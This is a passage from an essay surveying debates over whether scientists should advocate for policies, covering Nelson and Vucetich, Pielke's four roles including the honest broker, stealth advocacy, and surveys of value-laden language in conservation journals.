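Many scientists defend advocacy more simply. They say that science is full of values, so scientists can't avoid advocating and can't be blamed for it. Nelson and Vucetich rejected this argument with their comparison to bats and birds, even though the argument favours their side. They allowed that science might be advocacy for clear, rational thought, but that is different from advocating a policy. In an interview published as *Do Scientists Have a Special Responsibility to Engage in Political Advocacy?*, Nelson also told Matthew Nisbet that scientists might have a duty to advocate even if science were free of values.

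Nelson and Vucetich partly relied on the argument they rejected. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that anyone who provides facts about a policy has to filter and interpret them, which involves values, so providing facts is routinely a form of advocacy. From this they concluded that advocacy is nearly unavoidable. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a call to duty, because if biologists advocate whenever they give an official a fish count, most of them are already doing what Nelson and Vucetich want.

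Their standards for good advocacy are more useful. They said it should be justified and transparent. Advocacy is justified when the advocate sets out the whole argument for a policy, including the premises about values. A biologist who wants a dam removed would have to write something like this:

- The salmon run will probably die out if the dam stays.
- It will probably recover if the dam goes.
- The salmon run is worth more than the dam's water and electricity.
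- So the dam should go.

Readers can then see that biology supports the first two statements but not the third, and if the biologist is mistaken, they can at least find the mistake. Nelson and Vucetich thought scientists were most likely to go wrong by leaving out a premise like the third, or by presenting it as a fact or as something everyone accepts.

Advocacy is transparent when advocates use arguments they believe are sound, rather than ones they merely expect to persuade. The biologist would not be transparent if she promised the town council a boom in fishing tourism that she did not expect.

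Lackey could welcome both standards, because a scientist who met them could not be a stealth advocate. But the standards concern how people should advocate, and someone with no duty to advocate can follow them just as well.

### Whether citizens have a duty or only a right

Premise 5 is more controversial than Nelson and Vucetich supposed. Citizens of a democracy have a right to argue for policies, but few people would say that someone who votes and pays taxes is a bad citizen for never signing a petition. There are also too many issues for anyone to advocate to the best of their ability for everything they think is right.

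Nelson replied to Nisbet that a morally mature person is like a juggler with many obligations in the air, who will sometimes drop one. Dropping it does not show that it was never an obligation. Philosophers call such a duty imperfect. The duty to give to charity, for example, leaves people some choice about when to give and to whom.

Reading premise 5 this way makes it easier to believe but weakens the conclusion. A salmon biologist could fulfil an imperfect duty by campaigning for better schools and never mentioning dams. To conclude that she should advocate about dams, Nelson and Vucetich have to add that she can contribute more on that subject than on others, which is plausible.

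An imperfect duty also helps with a difficulty they raised themselves. If all scientists advocated, good scientists would disagree in public, some scientists would be dishonest, and policymaking would become more complicated. They accepted these problems for the sake of a better society. A blogger for the Ecological Society of America, in *Citizens first, scientists second*, wondered whether it might be better for representatives to deliver a clear message on scientists' behalf. If the duty is imperfect, some scientists can speak while others keep to their research.

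A right to advocate is enough for many purposes, such as objecting when an employer forbids a biologist to write to a newspaper. But criticising colleagues who prefer to stay silent requires the claim that scientists have a duty to advocate.

People in some professions do give up part of an ordinary citizen's freedom. Judges in many countries have to stay out of political campaigns so that people who lose in court can still believe the judge was fair. A government biologist who decides whether a species qualifies for legal protection is in a similar position, but a university biologist who makes no such decisions is not. This is the sort of argument for an exemption that Nelson and Vucetich asked their opponents to provide, but it covers only some scientists.

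The philosopher Bas van der Vossen, by contrast, argues that academics who study political issues have a duty to abstain from politics, even as private citizens, though other duties may outweigh it. He draws on psychological research showing how easily people's reasoning becomes biased, and thinks political involvement makes this worse. The political philosopher Thomas Fossen replies in *Academic Activism and the Climate Crisis* (2025) that withdrawing from politics does not cure bias, so scholars need ways of coping with it in any case. Fossen is right, though he concedes that taking part in protests probably increases bias. A biologist who already loves the animals she studies has reason to take that added risk seriously.

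### Whether the duty permits a scientist to use her authority

Some critics accept that scientists have a duty as citizens to advocate, but want them to do it only as citizens. L. A. Nielsen wrote in 2001 that scientists should advocate "as plain citizens", without using their special access and influence as professionals. Nelson and Vucetich compared this to telling philanthropists to promote their causes without spending any money. They thought a scholar's intellectual advantage was no more unfair than a rich person's financial one.

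The comparison is risky for them, because many people think it unfair that the rich can buy political influence, and many countries limit donations for that reason. It also equates knowledge with authority. Nielsen did not ask biologists to set aside what they know about salmon. A biologist who explains how a dam kills young fish gives her listeners something they can check. If she signs a petition as a professor of fisheries, she also asks them to trust her, and they may then trust her not only about the fish but also about whether the fish matter more than the electricity.

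Nelson and Vucetich can still fairly reply that she can't really set her title aside, because listeners need to know who she is to judge whether her claims about fish are reliable. The sensible course is for her to rely on her title for the factual premises and disclaim it for the value premise. Chan (2008) gave similar advice in *Value and Advocacy in Conservation Biology*, warning that scientists who do not say where the science ends are using people's respect for science to promote one trade-off between values over another. A disclaimer may not be enough, since newspaper readers could easily forget it and remember only that a professor made the argument.

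### Whether the definition of advocacy decides the matter

Nelson and Vucetich counted assessing a policy as advocacy because people who assess policies often promote or undermine one without realising it. Scott and Rachlow (2011) argued instead, in *Refocusing the Debate about Advocacy*, that scientists can evaluate policies without advocating any, as long as they do not say which one to adopt. They recommended if-then statements, like the earlier one about exotic species in nature reserves. Scientists who state a preference, particularly early on, align themselves with one part of the public and may seem to have an agenda.

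Each side could cite a survey of the profession's leaders, though surveys can't settle which definition of advocacy makes for a better argument. Scott and Rachlow invited 129 people who had served as officers or board members of three scientific societies since 1985, and 64 replied. The respondents largely agreed that promoting a particular policy is advocacy. Most also counted sharing results only with like-minded groups as advocacy, but didn't count sharing them with all interested parties. Nelson, however, told Nisbet about a then-unpublished survey in which leaders of conservation organisations agreed with his and Vucetich's definition more than with the others offered.

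Under Nelson and Vucetich's broad definition of advocacy, a biologist who compares two recovery plans and recommends neither has fulfilled her duty to advocate, and so has Lackey's ideal scientist. On this reading, the Citizenship Argument establishes a duty that hardly anyone in the dispute denies.

If advocacy means public support for a particular policy, the conclusion is controversial, but the premises need more support. Defenders of the argument would have to show that society benefits from hearing which plan the biologist prefers, beyond what it gains from her comparison of the plans, and that this extra benefit outweighs any extra loss of trust.

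Nelson and Vucetich could answer that premise 5 covers recommendations anyway, because a citizen who is justified in thinking one plan right must promote it. The argument then depends on whether citizens have such a duty. They could also answer that scientists can take sides even in if-then statements. A biologist who reports what each plan would do for the ecosystem, but not for farm incomes, favours one goal by reporting only on it. This is a fair criticism of many assessments, but the remedy is to report on more goals, and the criticism is no reason to call every assessment advocacy.

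Curry (2012), a climate scientist, reproduced much of Scott and Rachlow's paper in a blog post with the same title, *Refocusing the debate about advocacy*. Curry liked their criteria because scientists can use them to tell whether they are advocating. Garrard and colleagues thought the line between evaluating and stipulating rests on an oversimplified idea of objectivity, since values enter evaluations too. They agreed that scientists should widen the range of options under discussion, but saw no reason why the same scientists could not openly support one of them. Although values do enter evaluations, comparing two plans is still plainly different from asking a legislature to adopt one.

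### Which values to argue from, and where

Scientists who decide to advocate still have to choose which values to rely on. Odenbaugh distinguished advisers from advocates. Advisers recommend a course of action based on the public's values, as a doctor does with a patient's, while advocates also rely on their own. He thought nobody objects to advisers, and he defended advocates, but he wanted conservation biologists to be careful about which of their own values they use.

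In journals, conferences and policy forums, Odenbaugh advised biologists to argue from benefits to people, such as clean water and pollination, because biologists know about these benefits and nearly everyone cares about human welfare. He was more wary of the claim that species have intrinsic value, meaning value apart from any use to people. Philosophers disagree about it, and biologists struggle to defend it. When the writer David Takacs interviewed leading biologists, David Ehrenfeld said he couldn't prove that biological diversity has value and just believed it. Jerry Franklin basically agreed that species have intrinsic value but had not given it much thought. Odenbaugh would keep such claims for informal settings, where audiences expect scientists to talk about their personal values. This was advice about prudence, since he thought that ecological systems can have intrinsic value.

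But arguments from usefulness do not protect every species. The philosopher Mark Sagoff pointed out that when one species disappears, another can often fill its role in the ecosystem. Odenbaugh replied that ecosystems have only a limited supply of such substitutes. That is a good reason to save many species, but it gives little support for saving any particular rare one. For example, little of Nevada's plant life probably depended on the Carson wandering skipper for pollination. A biologist who wants to save the butterfly for its own sake, but talks about pollination because it sounds more respectable, fails Nelson and Vucetich's test of transparency.

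Chan gave the opposite advice. He wanted conservation biologists to say openly that they value biodiversity for itself, and to learn enough ethics to defend that claim. Otherwise, people would suspect a hidden agenda when conservation biologists asked farmers or fishers to accept losses for the sake of wildlife. But he distinguished advocating a value from advocating a policy, because every policy involves trade-offs with other values, such as justice or people's livelihoods. When scientists argue that a particular policy must follow because a species is in danger, they treat biodiversity as something that must never be traded against anything else. Chan thought this made them look like fanatics and drove away potential allies, including social scientists.

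Chan's distinction is the clearest in this literature, but it leaves scientists little room to recommend policies. If two salmon plans cost farmers the same and one saves more fish, a biologist may recommend it. If the plan that saves more fish costs farmers more, she may not recommend it as a biologist, because the choice depends on how much weight to give the farmers. Most real choices involve this kind of trade-off. Chan concluded that the question is how to advocate rather than whether to, yet on policy his rule is close to Lackey's. He was more willing to encourage a third kind of advocacy, in which the Society for Conservation Biology would press universities to give scientists the time and training for public work.

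In *Values Are a Good Thing in Conservation Biology*, Noss would let the biologist recommend the costlier plan as long as she stated the goals it served. He openly traced his own motives to childhood, when he saw developers destroy his favourite places and vowed to learn enough about the creatures that lived there to help defend them. He thought such feelings went too far when they led a scientist to look for data to back a conclusion already reached, or to cite only papers that supported it.

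Noss also quoted the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who wrote that scientists who treat positions of different merit as equal are practising bias. Noss applied this to the position that the diversity of life is worthless, which he attributed to the "pro-growth element" of society. But few of his opponents need to believe anything so extreme. A farmer who wants to keep a dam may value salmon but value water for the crops more. Shrader-Frechette's point does not help a biologist show that the farmer is wrong.

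Garrard and colleagues put less weight on the individual scientist's motives. They said there was little evidence that advocacy harms credibility. They answered the belief that advocacy is a job for campaign groups, not part of science, by saying that those groups had turned much of their attention to climate change and tended to favour charismatic animals over scientifically defensible priorities. They also disputed the belief that scientists must be value-free, arguing that objectivity belongs to a diverse scientific community rather than to any one member. For example, most primatologists before the 1970s believed that males dominated primate societies. Women who entered the field asked different questions, studied female primates more closely and found evidence that overturned the belief.

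Their first practical proposal was for ecologists to ask how their laboratory's culture, their funders and their own values have influenced their work, and to disclose the influences that matter. A scientist might state that she values grasslands and already believed they were under threat. They also wanted conservation to copy medicine, where specialists study how to get research findings into practice. Finally, they asked professional societies to support members who speak out and to take public positions of their own, as the American Medical Association did on seatbelts.

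The women in the primatology example corrected a shared assumption because they came to the field with a different outlook. Such correction may be less likely in conservation biology. Nearly all conservation biologists want to preserve species, so their community is least diverse on the value that opponents think distorts its work. Disclosing values helps outsiders more than colleagues, who usually expect an ecologist to value grasslands.

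### Calls for scientists to protest

Noss thought camping in the tops of redwoods or lying down in front of bulldozers was often legitimate, but not usually for scientists. Some scientists now want their colleagues to join this kind of activism. Most are concerned mainly with climate change, though two conservation scientists made one of the best-known appeals.

Gardner and Wordley, in *Scientists must act on our own warnings to humanity* (2019), wrote that scientists had published warnings, voted, lobbied and marched, and that none of this had worked on the scale required. They concluded that scientists have a moral duty to join the popular movements demanding action, and urged them to take part in civil disobedience. They anticipated the objection that this bypasses the proper channels, and replied that fossil fuel companies have far better access to those channels, having spent over $125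 million on lobbying in the United States in 2018 alone.

This argument adds to the social harm argument the premise that protest will succeed where ordinary advocacy has failed. As evidence, Gardner and Wordley cited research finding that sustained action by 3.5% of a population is enough to topple even a dictatorship. In Britain, that would be more than two million people. Toppling a dictator is also a different task from persuading a democracy to change its energy supply. Gardner and Wordley acknowledged that it was too early to tell how recent protests had affected policy.

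They did not expect everyone to risk arrest, and suggested that scientists could also give talks or help with organising. Scientists who protest can also lose their jobs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory fired the Earth scientist Rose Abramoff after she took the stage at a scientific conference in December 2022 with a banner that read "out of the lab and into the streets".

Members of the protest movement Scientist Rebellion made a similar appeal in *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics* (2022), asking life scientists to return to the activism of earlier generations of academics. Elliott argued in *A privilege to know, a duty to act* (2026) that advocacy and activism, sometimes including disruptive protest, should be an integral part of being a scientist. Anguelovski, Corbera and colleagues wrote in *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of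 science-based activism* (2025) that scientists have a right and a responsibility to engage in activism. But their definition of activism includes translating research into something society can use, so a scientist could agree with them without ever joining a protest.

Ulf Büntgen, a geographer at Cambridge, urged scholars to have no vested interest in the outcome of their studies and worried that activists who pretend to be scientists could damage academic credibility, according to the student newspaper Varsity. Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe replied in *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism* (2024) that activism does not inherently lead to biased science and that nobody can or should make science value-free. The climate science blog RealClimate (2024) suggested that people sometimes criticise a scientist for advocating at all to avoid explaining why their own values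 differ. That is probably true of some critics, but it does not answer Büntgen's concern about vested interests. The concern applies to protesters on any side, since a researcher who has gone to jail for a cause may find it harder than most to publish evidence against it.

Fossen's defence of protest in *Academic Activism and the Climate Crisis* starts from the historian Naomi Oreskes's idea of the scientist as a sentinel, who must warn society about dangers that ordinary people could not discover for themselves. He distinguishes protest from warning because a warning leaves people free to decide what to do, while protesters put pressure on them. He justifies protest as a way to help warnings get through when powerful interests obstruct them. He does not accept that governments have heard the warnings and chosen to live with the risk, because they promised in the Paris Agreement to keep warming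 well below 2°C.

He bases the argument on membership of the academic community rather than on expertise, so it applies to a scholar of ancient Mesopotamia as much as to a climate scientist. But he does not claim that all academics have a duty to protest, and he advises those who protest to show restraint in pressing for very specific policies.

Some critics object that scientists who protest in lab coats claim a higher standing than their fellow citizens. Fossen replies that these scientists are drawing attention to findings that governments have neglected, not claiming that their own political judgment counts for more. Onlookers may still see the lab coat as a claim to higher standing. Fossen had joined protests but had so far declined to wear a lab coat, though he had come to think this might be too cautious.

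He also says that his argument does not automatically extend to other causes. It requires that scientists have revealed a danger and that powerful interests have kept their warnings from taking effect. Many local conservation disputes would not meet the second condition, because farmers who want to keep a dam may have heard the biologists' warnings and still want the water.

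## The honest broker and other middle positions

Lackey wanted scientists to inform policymakers without recommending anything, while Nelson and Vucetich thought scientists had a duty to recommend what they believed was right. Roger Pielke, who had long worked on climate policy, made the best-known attempt to accommodate both views in his book *The Honest Broker: Making Sense of Science in Policy and Politics* (2007). He described four roles scientists can play in public decisions. He considered all four legitimate in the right circumstances, but thought scientists do harm when they play one role while claiming to play another.

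### Four roles from two questions

Pielke derived the roles from two questions, one about science and one about what experts contribute to democracy. James Madison, the fourth U.S. president, saw politics as a contest between groups with competing interests. In such a contest, a scientist can back one group or stay out. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought the public takes part mainly by choosing among options that leaders and experts put forward. If he was right, experts help most by making those options clear.

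The question about science is how research relates to decisions. In the linear model, research comes first and policy follows from it. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (2022), an essay from 4S, a scholarly society that studies science, describes this model as the idea that agreement on facts can or must drive political agreement. In the stakeholder model, research that bears on policy is not free of values, and its users should have some influence over what scientists study.

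Each pair of answers gives one role:

| | Linear model | Stakeholder model |
|---|---|---|
| Madison: interests compete | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider: the public chooses among options | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

In the opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, Pielke imagined a visitor who asks a local where to eat dinner. A pure scientist, who publishes findings and takes no part in decisions, would hand over the government's dietary guidelines. A science arbiter, who provides facts but no recommendations, would answer the visitor's questions as a hotel concierge does. An issue advocate, who argues for one option, would steer the visitor to a favourite restaurant. An honest broker, who sets out a wide range of options and their consequences and leaves the choice to others, would provide information about every restaurant in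 town.

Wolves are a harder case than restaurants. Suppose that a government is deciding whether to end legal protection for a wolf population, and that a biologist has studied these wolves for years. With invented numbers, she might say the following:

- As a pure scientist, she would write in a journal, "The population grew from 150 wolves to 600 in 20 years."
- As a science arbiter, she would tell an official who asked about the risk, "Ending protection would raise the chance that the wolves die out within a century from about 1% to about 10%."
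- As an issue advocate, she would say, "The government should keep protecting the wolves, because a 10% chance of losing them is too high a price for saving some sheep."
- As an honest broker, she would say, "You could keep protection, end it everywhere or end it only near farms, and here is what we expect each choice to do to the wolves, the sheep and the budget."

The arbiter can answer because the official asked a question that data can address. If he had asked whether the wolves had "recovered", she would have needed to ask what he meant, since that word, like "endangered", is partly a value judgment. The broker goes further by mentioning an option the official may not have considered, which is to end protection only near farms.

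### When each role fits

In the chapter *Values*, Pielke used a thought experiment to show how the right role depends on the dispute. About 50 people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming and have to decide whether to shelter in the basement. They all want to survive, so they need to know where the tornado is, how strong it is and how soon it will arrive. Then the same people have to decide whether their community should permit abortion, and no further research would bring the two sides to agree.

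Pielke called these situations tornado politics and abortion politics. In *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, Pannell (2007) relayed Pielke's list of contrasts between them. For example, people want a comprehensive analysis in tornado politics but a selective one in abortion politics. Pielke considered neither kind of politics necessarily better. Pannell added that scientists sometimes treat abortion politics as tornado politics, citing climate change as an obvious example.

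A pure scientist or a science arbiter can tell people what they need to know when they agree on values and the facts are fairly certain. If people disagree about values, or the facts are very uncertain, a scientist who wants to take part has to choose between narrowing the options as an issue advocate and clarifying or widening them as an honest broker. Uncertainty matters even among people who want the same thing, because they may disagree about which risks to take.

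The wolf dispute is mostly abortion politics, because ranchers and wolf enthusiasts would still disagree even if they agreed on the number of wolves. But a law can settle the question of values in advance. If a statute ended protection once the risk of extinction fell below 5%, the agency applying it would need only an arbiter to estimate the risk. A legislature considering changing the 5% threshold would face abortion politics again, and would have more use for a broker.

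A 2008 review of Pielke's book in American Scientist objected that the line between the two kinds of politics moves as knowledge grows. One of its examples, that biology no longer gives anyone grounds to defend racial discrimination, is poor because the case against discrimination never depended on biology. A better one is cell reprogramming, which might defuse the argument over embryonic stem cells by replacing a technique that many people find objectionable. Scientists would then have ended a dispute about values by finding another option, without changing anyone's values. That is a good argument for looking for new options, which Pielke also wants brokers to do.

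### Stealth advocacy

The biologist could also say, "The science shows that it is too soon to end protection." She would sound like an arbiter while arguing for a policy. Her research puts the risk at 10%, but it doesn't show that 10% is too high. Pielke called this stealth issue advocacy, which means promoting a policy while claiming only to report facts.

In the last chapter of his book, Pielke wrote that issue advocates have "a noble role in any democracy", and that scientists may lend their expertise to a party or campaign as any citizen may. But he thought that issue advocacy was crowding out the other roles, often because scientists practised it while calling themselves pure scientists or arbiters. He treated this disguised advocacy as the main danger. If biologists who want wolves protected say that protection follows from the science, ranchers have a reason to find biologists who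 say the opposite. The two sides then argue about population models when they really disagree about how much wolves are worth, and officials find it harder to learn anything from either side's experts.

Belief in the linear model makes stealth advocacy easy to commit by accident. A biologist who thinks that the right policy follows from the facts will not notice that she has added a value judgment, so she will not declare it. Writers disagree about whether this counts as stealth advocacy. In his later newsletter series *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke described the stealth advocate as someone who "seeks to hide their advocacy", which implies intent. Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, also applies the term to scientists who do not notice the policy position implied in their own research or statements, which brings it close to Lackey's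 normative science. A biologist who is hiding her preference can admit it, but one who has not noticed hers may need someone with different interests, such as a sheep farmer, to read the draft.

Pielke's treatment of John Holdren, an environmental scientist who later became President Obama's science adviser, shows how hard it can be to identify a stealth advocate. Holdren had attacked *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a book by Bjørn Lomborg, and said exposing its errors was "not a political act but a scientific duty". Pielke saw this as an example of the linear model, because it implied that people must get the science right before they can discuss policy. The reviewer in *American Scientist* defended Holdren, suggesting he may have been standing up for the careful consensus-building of expert committees. Correcting a factual error is not advocacy, and even Lackey wanted scientists to do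 it. Holdren went further only if he also implied that a particular policy followed from correcting Lomborg's errors.

In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2008), a review of Pielke's book, Bruce L. R. Smith argued that Pielke was worrying about the wrong people. He called scientists "bit players" compared with congressional staff, civil servants and journalists. In his view, politicians use anyone who can advance their cause and assume that every adviser has an interest. If Smith is right, stealth advocacy fools few officials, though it may still fool newspaper readers, who have less practice at judging an expert's motives.

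### What the broker leaves out

A broker who tries to present everything and let others choose still makes value judgments, because nobody can present everything. Donner made this point in a blog post, *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement*, using an example from Pielke's work. Pielke had written a newspaper article about hurricane trends and storm protection, and Donner suggested on Twitter that it was misleading. After some argument about methods, Pielke cheerfully admitted that his 700-word article left out most aspects of hurricane preparation. Donner agreed that his complaint had been a little absurd, but Pielke had still had to judge which findings deserved a mention.

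The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had suggested years earlier that publishing the detailed evidence separately would partly solve the problem. Donner pointed out that scientists still have to choose which evidence to include, and that few people will read it.

The same problem arises when the wolf biologist draws up a list of options for the government. Her table, again with invented numbers, might look like this:

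| Option | Chance that the wolves die out within 100 years | Sheep killed each year | Public cost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep full protection | 1% | 300 | $1 million |
| Let hunters shoot wolves near farms | 3% | 150 | $1.2 million |
| Pay government marksmen to shoot wolves near farms | 3% | 150 | $2 million |
| End protection everywhere | 10% | 100 | $0.5 million |

The table shows that ending protection everywhere would save 50 more sheep a year than letting hunters shoot near farms, but the wolves' extinction risk would be seven percentage points higher. It also seems to rule out the marksmen, who get the same results as the hunters and cost more. A broker can say so without taking sides, because nobody who cares only about wolves, sheep and money has a reason to prefer the marksmen.

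But some people object to killing wolves for sport, and they might pay $800,000 a year to avoid it. If the biologist adds a column for sport hunting, the marksmen become a reasonable choice again. She has also left out guard dogs, which might save sheep without killing any wolves. So she can influence the decision by what she leaves out, even if every number in the table is correct.

Pielke's definition allows for some of this. In a passage quoted in Adler's *Devaluing Science* (2007), he asked the broker to make "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", which is less than listing every possibility. His favourite illustration was a travel website, which shows people their options without telling them which to choose. But even that website has to put one of its 300 flights at the top of the page. Brokering is therefore a matter of degree, as policy neutrality was in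 the case of inductive risk. A biologist who shows ranchers and wolf enthusiasts a draft of her table and asks what is missing will come closer to honest brokering than one who works alone.

### Whether one person can do it

Smith called the honest broker "a unicorn", a person with no agenda, institutional interest or values, and said that nobody had ever seen one in Washington. For the most part, Pielke does not expect individuals to play the role alone, though the objection would be decisive if he did. impact_analysis' blog post *Honest Brokers and Concern Trolls* (2009) quotes a review in the journal *Minerva*, according to which brokers are usually interdisciplinary advisory bodies because they have to draw on many perspectives. The example given is the former U.S. Office of Technology Assessment, whose reports presented several possible policies and explained how they related to scientific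 and policy disputes.

Pielke was firmer about this in the newsletter, where he wrote that it is very hard for an individual to act as a broker or even an arbiter, especially on a highly political issue, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. He thought both jobs should go to committees, ideally authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers.

Smith's better objection to committees was that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, is already the kind of broad committee that Pielke recommended as a safeguard, yet Pielke accused it of stealth advocacy. If the accusation is fair, a broad committee is not enough. Donner, in *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy*, described the IPCC more favourably. Its panels sometimes spend hours or days on how people will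 understand a single word, and one report stated that deciding whether human influence on the climate is "dangerous" involves value judgments as well as risk assessment. A stealth advocate would avoid acknowledging those value judgments openly. The statement does not prove that the rest of the report is equally careful, but other committees could copy the practice.

A committee's membership matters as much as its size. Ten conservation biologists would probably all think of wolves before sheep, so a committee on the wolf question would also need an agricultural economist and someone who has kept livestock. Pielke admitted in the newsletter that authoritative advisory bodies sometimes slip into issue advocacy, and said this had been a big problem during the COVID-19 pandemic.

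Some decisions don't need a broker. Pielke said that advocacy groups may together cover the whole range of choices, in which case officials can learn about the options by listening to all the groups. In the wolf dispute, though, wildlife groups would argue for full protection and ranchers for none, and perhaps nobody would propose a compromise such as guard dogs. Brokers are most useful when compromises are the only options that no group argues for.

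Smith recalled that at a conference in 2003 he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they consulted most often for scientific advice. Both said their favourite lobbyist, explaining that lobbyists knew what the staff needed, answered quickly and presented both sides fairly, because inaccurate information would ruin their reputations. Only two people said this, but it suggests that officials can trust someone whose preferences they know, which is more credit than academics usually give open advocates. It may not apply to scientists, since a lobbyist has to be accurate to be welcome next month, and a professor who testifies once doesn't have that incentive.

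### Whether more options are always better

The American Scientist reviewer also doubted that scientists should widen the range of choice when people are deeply divided. In 1984 Britain's Warnock Commission recommended letting researchers experiment on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under state regulation. The reviewer thought this limit had served both science and the public by ending a paralysing dispute, which a longer list of options might have prolonged.

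This is a good argument for letting an official body recommend a single option when a government has asked it to find a compromise. It is a weaker argument for individual scientists doing the same uninvited. People with different values negotiated the 14-day limit, and embryologists could not have discovered it in a laboratory.

Pielke and the reviewer also disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Pielke complained that climate scientists had embraced it too eagerly, when their findings could have supported many other policies. The reviewer replied that it was worth supporting anyway, because a treaty keeps countries talking and they can improve its terms later. That may well be true, but it is a claim about diplomacy, which is not climate scientists' area of expertise. A scientist who supported Kyoto for this reason was an issue advocate and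 should have said so.

Long lists of options can also cause delay. When a tornado is approaching, an expert should tell everybody to get into the basement rather than discuss five kinds of shelter. Pielke would agree, because he does not recommend brokers for tornado politics. It is harder to decide what to do when one option seems plainly better to the scientist but not to the people who would pay for it. Delay then favours whoever benefits from the current situation, such as the owners of a dam that is killing salmon, or the wolves, which stay protected while people argue.

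Nelson and Vucetich would reject the distinction between brokers and advocates. They count assessing a policy as advocacy, so to them the biologist with her table is already an advocate. They named Pielke among the writers who hold that merely providing facts is not advocacy, and suggested that scientists may be unqualified to recognise the values involved in providing them. The column missing from the biologist's table supports their point. But the broker also comes close to meeting their standard for good advocacy, which is to set out the whole argument, including its premises about values. She supplies the factual premises for every option and leaves the value premise for someone else to fill in.

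The American Scientist reviewer suggested instead that advisers be honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives and disclose the limits of what they know. In the wolf case, the biologist would report that the risk of ending protection is 4% under one population model and 15% under another, and explain why they differ. This is more modest than Pielke's proposal, and an individual scientist can do it without a committee, but it helps less with the dispute between wolf lovers and sheep farmers.

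### Grading by subject and by degree

Pielke sorted scientists by what they do with the available options. Other writers have sorted advocacy in other ways. Brussard and Tull, who wrote about the Carson wandering skipper, distinguished four kinds by subject. One is professional advocacy, such as giving agency heads the reprints about pikas. They thought the other three were equally or more important:

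- Advocacy for science means explaining how science works and trying to make sure that officials do not ignore inconvenient results.
- Advocacy for ecosystem services means telling people what nature does for them. Brussard and Tull's examples include free-tailed bats in Texas, which eat a major cotton pest and so save farmers an estimated $741,000 a year.
- Advocacy for the natural world means getting people, especially children, outdoors, and defending university field courses from administrators who want to cut them.

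A biologist could do all of this without supporting any particular policy, so most of it is not policy advocacy as defined here. The list shows how much public work remains open to a scientist who fully accepts Lackey's case. It helps less with the wolf biologist's problem of what to tell an official who has to make a decision.

Their skipper negotiation, in which they kept data, conjecture and opinion apart, is more helpful there. In Pielke's terms, they were arbiters for part of it and advocates for another. Smith had complained that Pielke's categories blur when anyone applies them to a real body such as the IPCC, which may play several roles at once. They blur less when applied to statements rather than to people or institutions. The wolf biologist can give the official a risk estimate and then her own opinion, as long as he can tell which is which.

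Brussard and Tull also described a case in which staying close to the data did not protect the staff of the Fish Passage Center, who counted fish travelling around dams on the Snake and Columbia rivers. After a federal judge used their data and recommendations to justify ordering the release of more water for the fish, a senator from Idaho retaliated by moving to end the center's funding. An appeals court at least temporarily blocked the cut. The center had made recommendations as well as counts, so it was not a pure arbiter, but a count of dead fish alone would have been just as inconvenient for anyone who wanted to keep the water behind the dams.

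Donner replaced separate roles with a continuum that has science at one end and advocacy at the other. He was writing for climate scientists, but the wolf biologist can use it too. She starts at the scientific end by saying that there are 600 wolves. She moves along it when she says that the population could probably survive some hunting, further when she calls a 10% risk of extinction dangerous, and reaches the other end when she tells the government to keep protection. Donner argued that three things tend to increase along the way:

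- the influence of the scientist's worldview on her judgments;
- the uncertainty of those judgments, because she has to rely on additional models or ways of making decisions;
- the risk to her professional standing, because both scientists and the public expect science to be objective.

Unlike Pielke's four boxes, the continuum has room for statements such as calling a risk "dangerous", which falls somewhere between reporting a number and recommending a policy. But the three things do not always increase together, so Donner seems right to have called the continuum approximate. A forecast of how many wolves there will be in 2100 is very uncertain but involves few values. The opinion that nobody should kill wolves for sport is nearly all values and depends on few uncertain facts.

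He also wrote that the only wrong position on it is "one assigned by others or chosen without careful reflection". This is too generous, because a stealth advocate may have reflected carefully before deciding to present her preference as a finding. Pielke's framework is stricter, because it requires scientists to be open about their chosen role as well as to think about it.

Donner and Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, later argued in *Scientific advocacy* (Schmidt and Donner, 2017) that the risks to a scientist's reputation depend on how far the audience shares the values behind the scientist's position. If so, a biologist who calls for continued protection of wolves risks little at a meeting of wolf enthusiasts but more among sheep farmers, who may then also doubt her when she tells them how many wolves there are.

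## What the journals show

Lackey relied on his own experience when he said that normative science was common. In 2007, Scott and colleagues checked the claim by reading 270 research papers published from 2000 to 2004, 45 from each of six journals. One journal was *Conservation Biology*, and the other five covered applied ecology, forestry, rangeland, wildlife and fisheries. They left out editorials, essays and reviews, where readers expect opinions.

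Three people from a team of eight independently read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusions. They marked every paragraph for value-laden language, such as "massive degradation", "detrimental" or "suffered from lower nesting success", and for any stated preference for a policy or a way of managing land or wildlife.

| | Value-laden language | Stated policy preference |
|---|---|---|
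| Papers with at least one instance | 94% | 55% |
| Paragraphs in the average paper | 35% | 8% |
| Paragraphs in conclusions | 56% | 31% |
| Paragraphs in *Conservation Biology* | 58% | 25% |

*Conservation Biology* had significantly more of both than any other journal. The *Journal of Range Management* had the least value-laden language, at 35% of paragraphs. (The figures for journals appear to give each part of a paper equal weight, however short, which would explain why even the lowest of them matches the average for all papers.)

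Scott and colleagues also showed how authors could have avoided stating a preference. One paper had found that artificial pools are "ecological traps" for amphibians in most years, meaning that the animals choose to breed there but do badly. It concluded that people should avoid making such pools or should give them adequate size, depth and shading. The rewritten version says instead that the traps "can be avoided if" nobody creates the pools or if they have adequate size, depth and shading. A landowner who wants a pool and doesn't care about amphibians can accept that version without acting on it. But it keeps the word "adequate", which makes sense only to someone who wants the amphibians to breed successfully, so it seems easier to remove a recommendation from a paper than to remove every value.

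### How much the count proves

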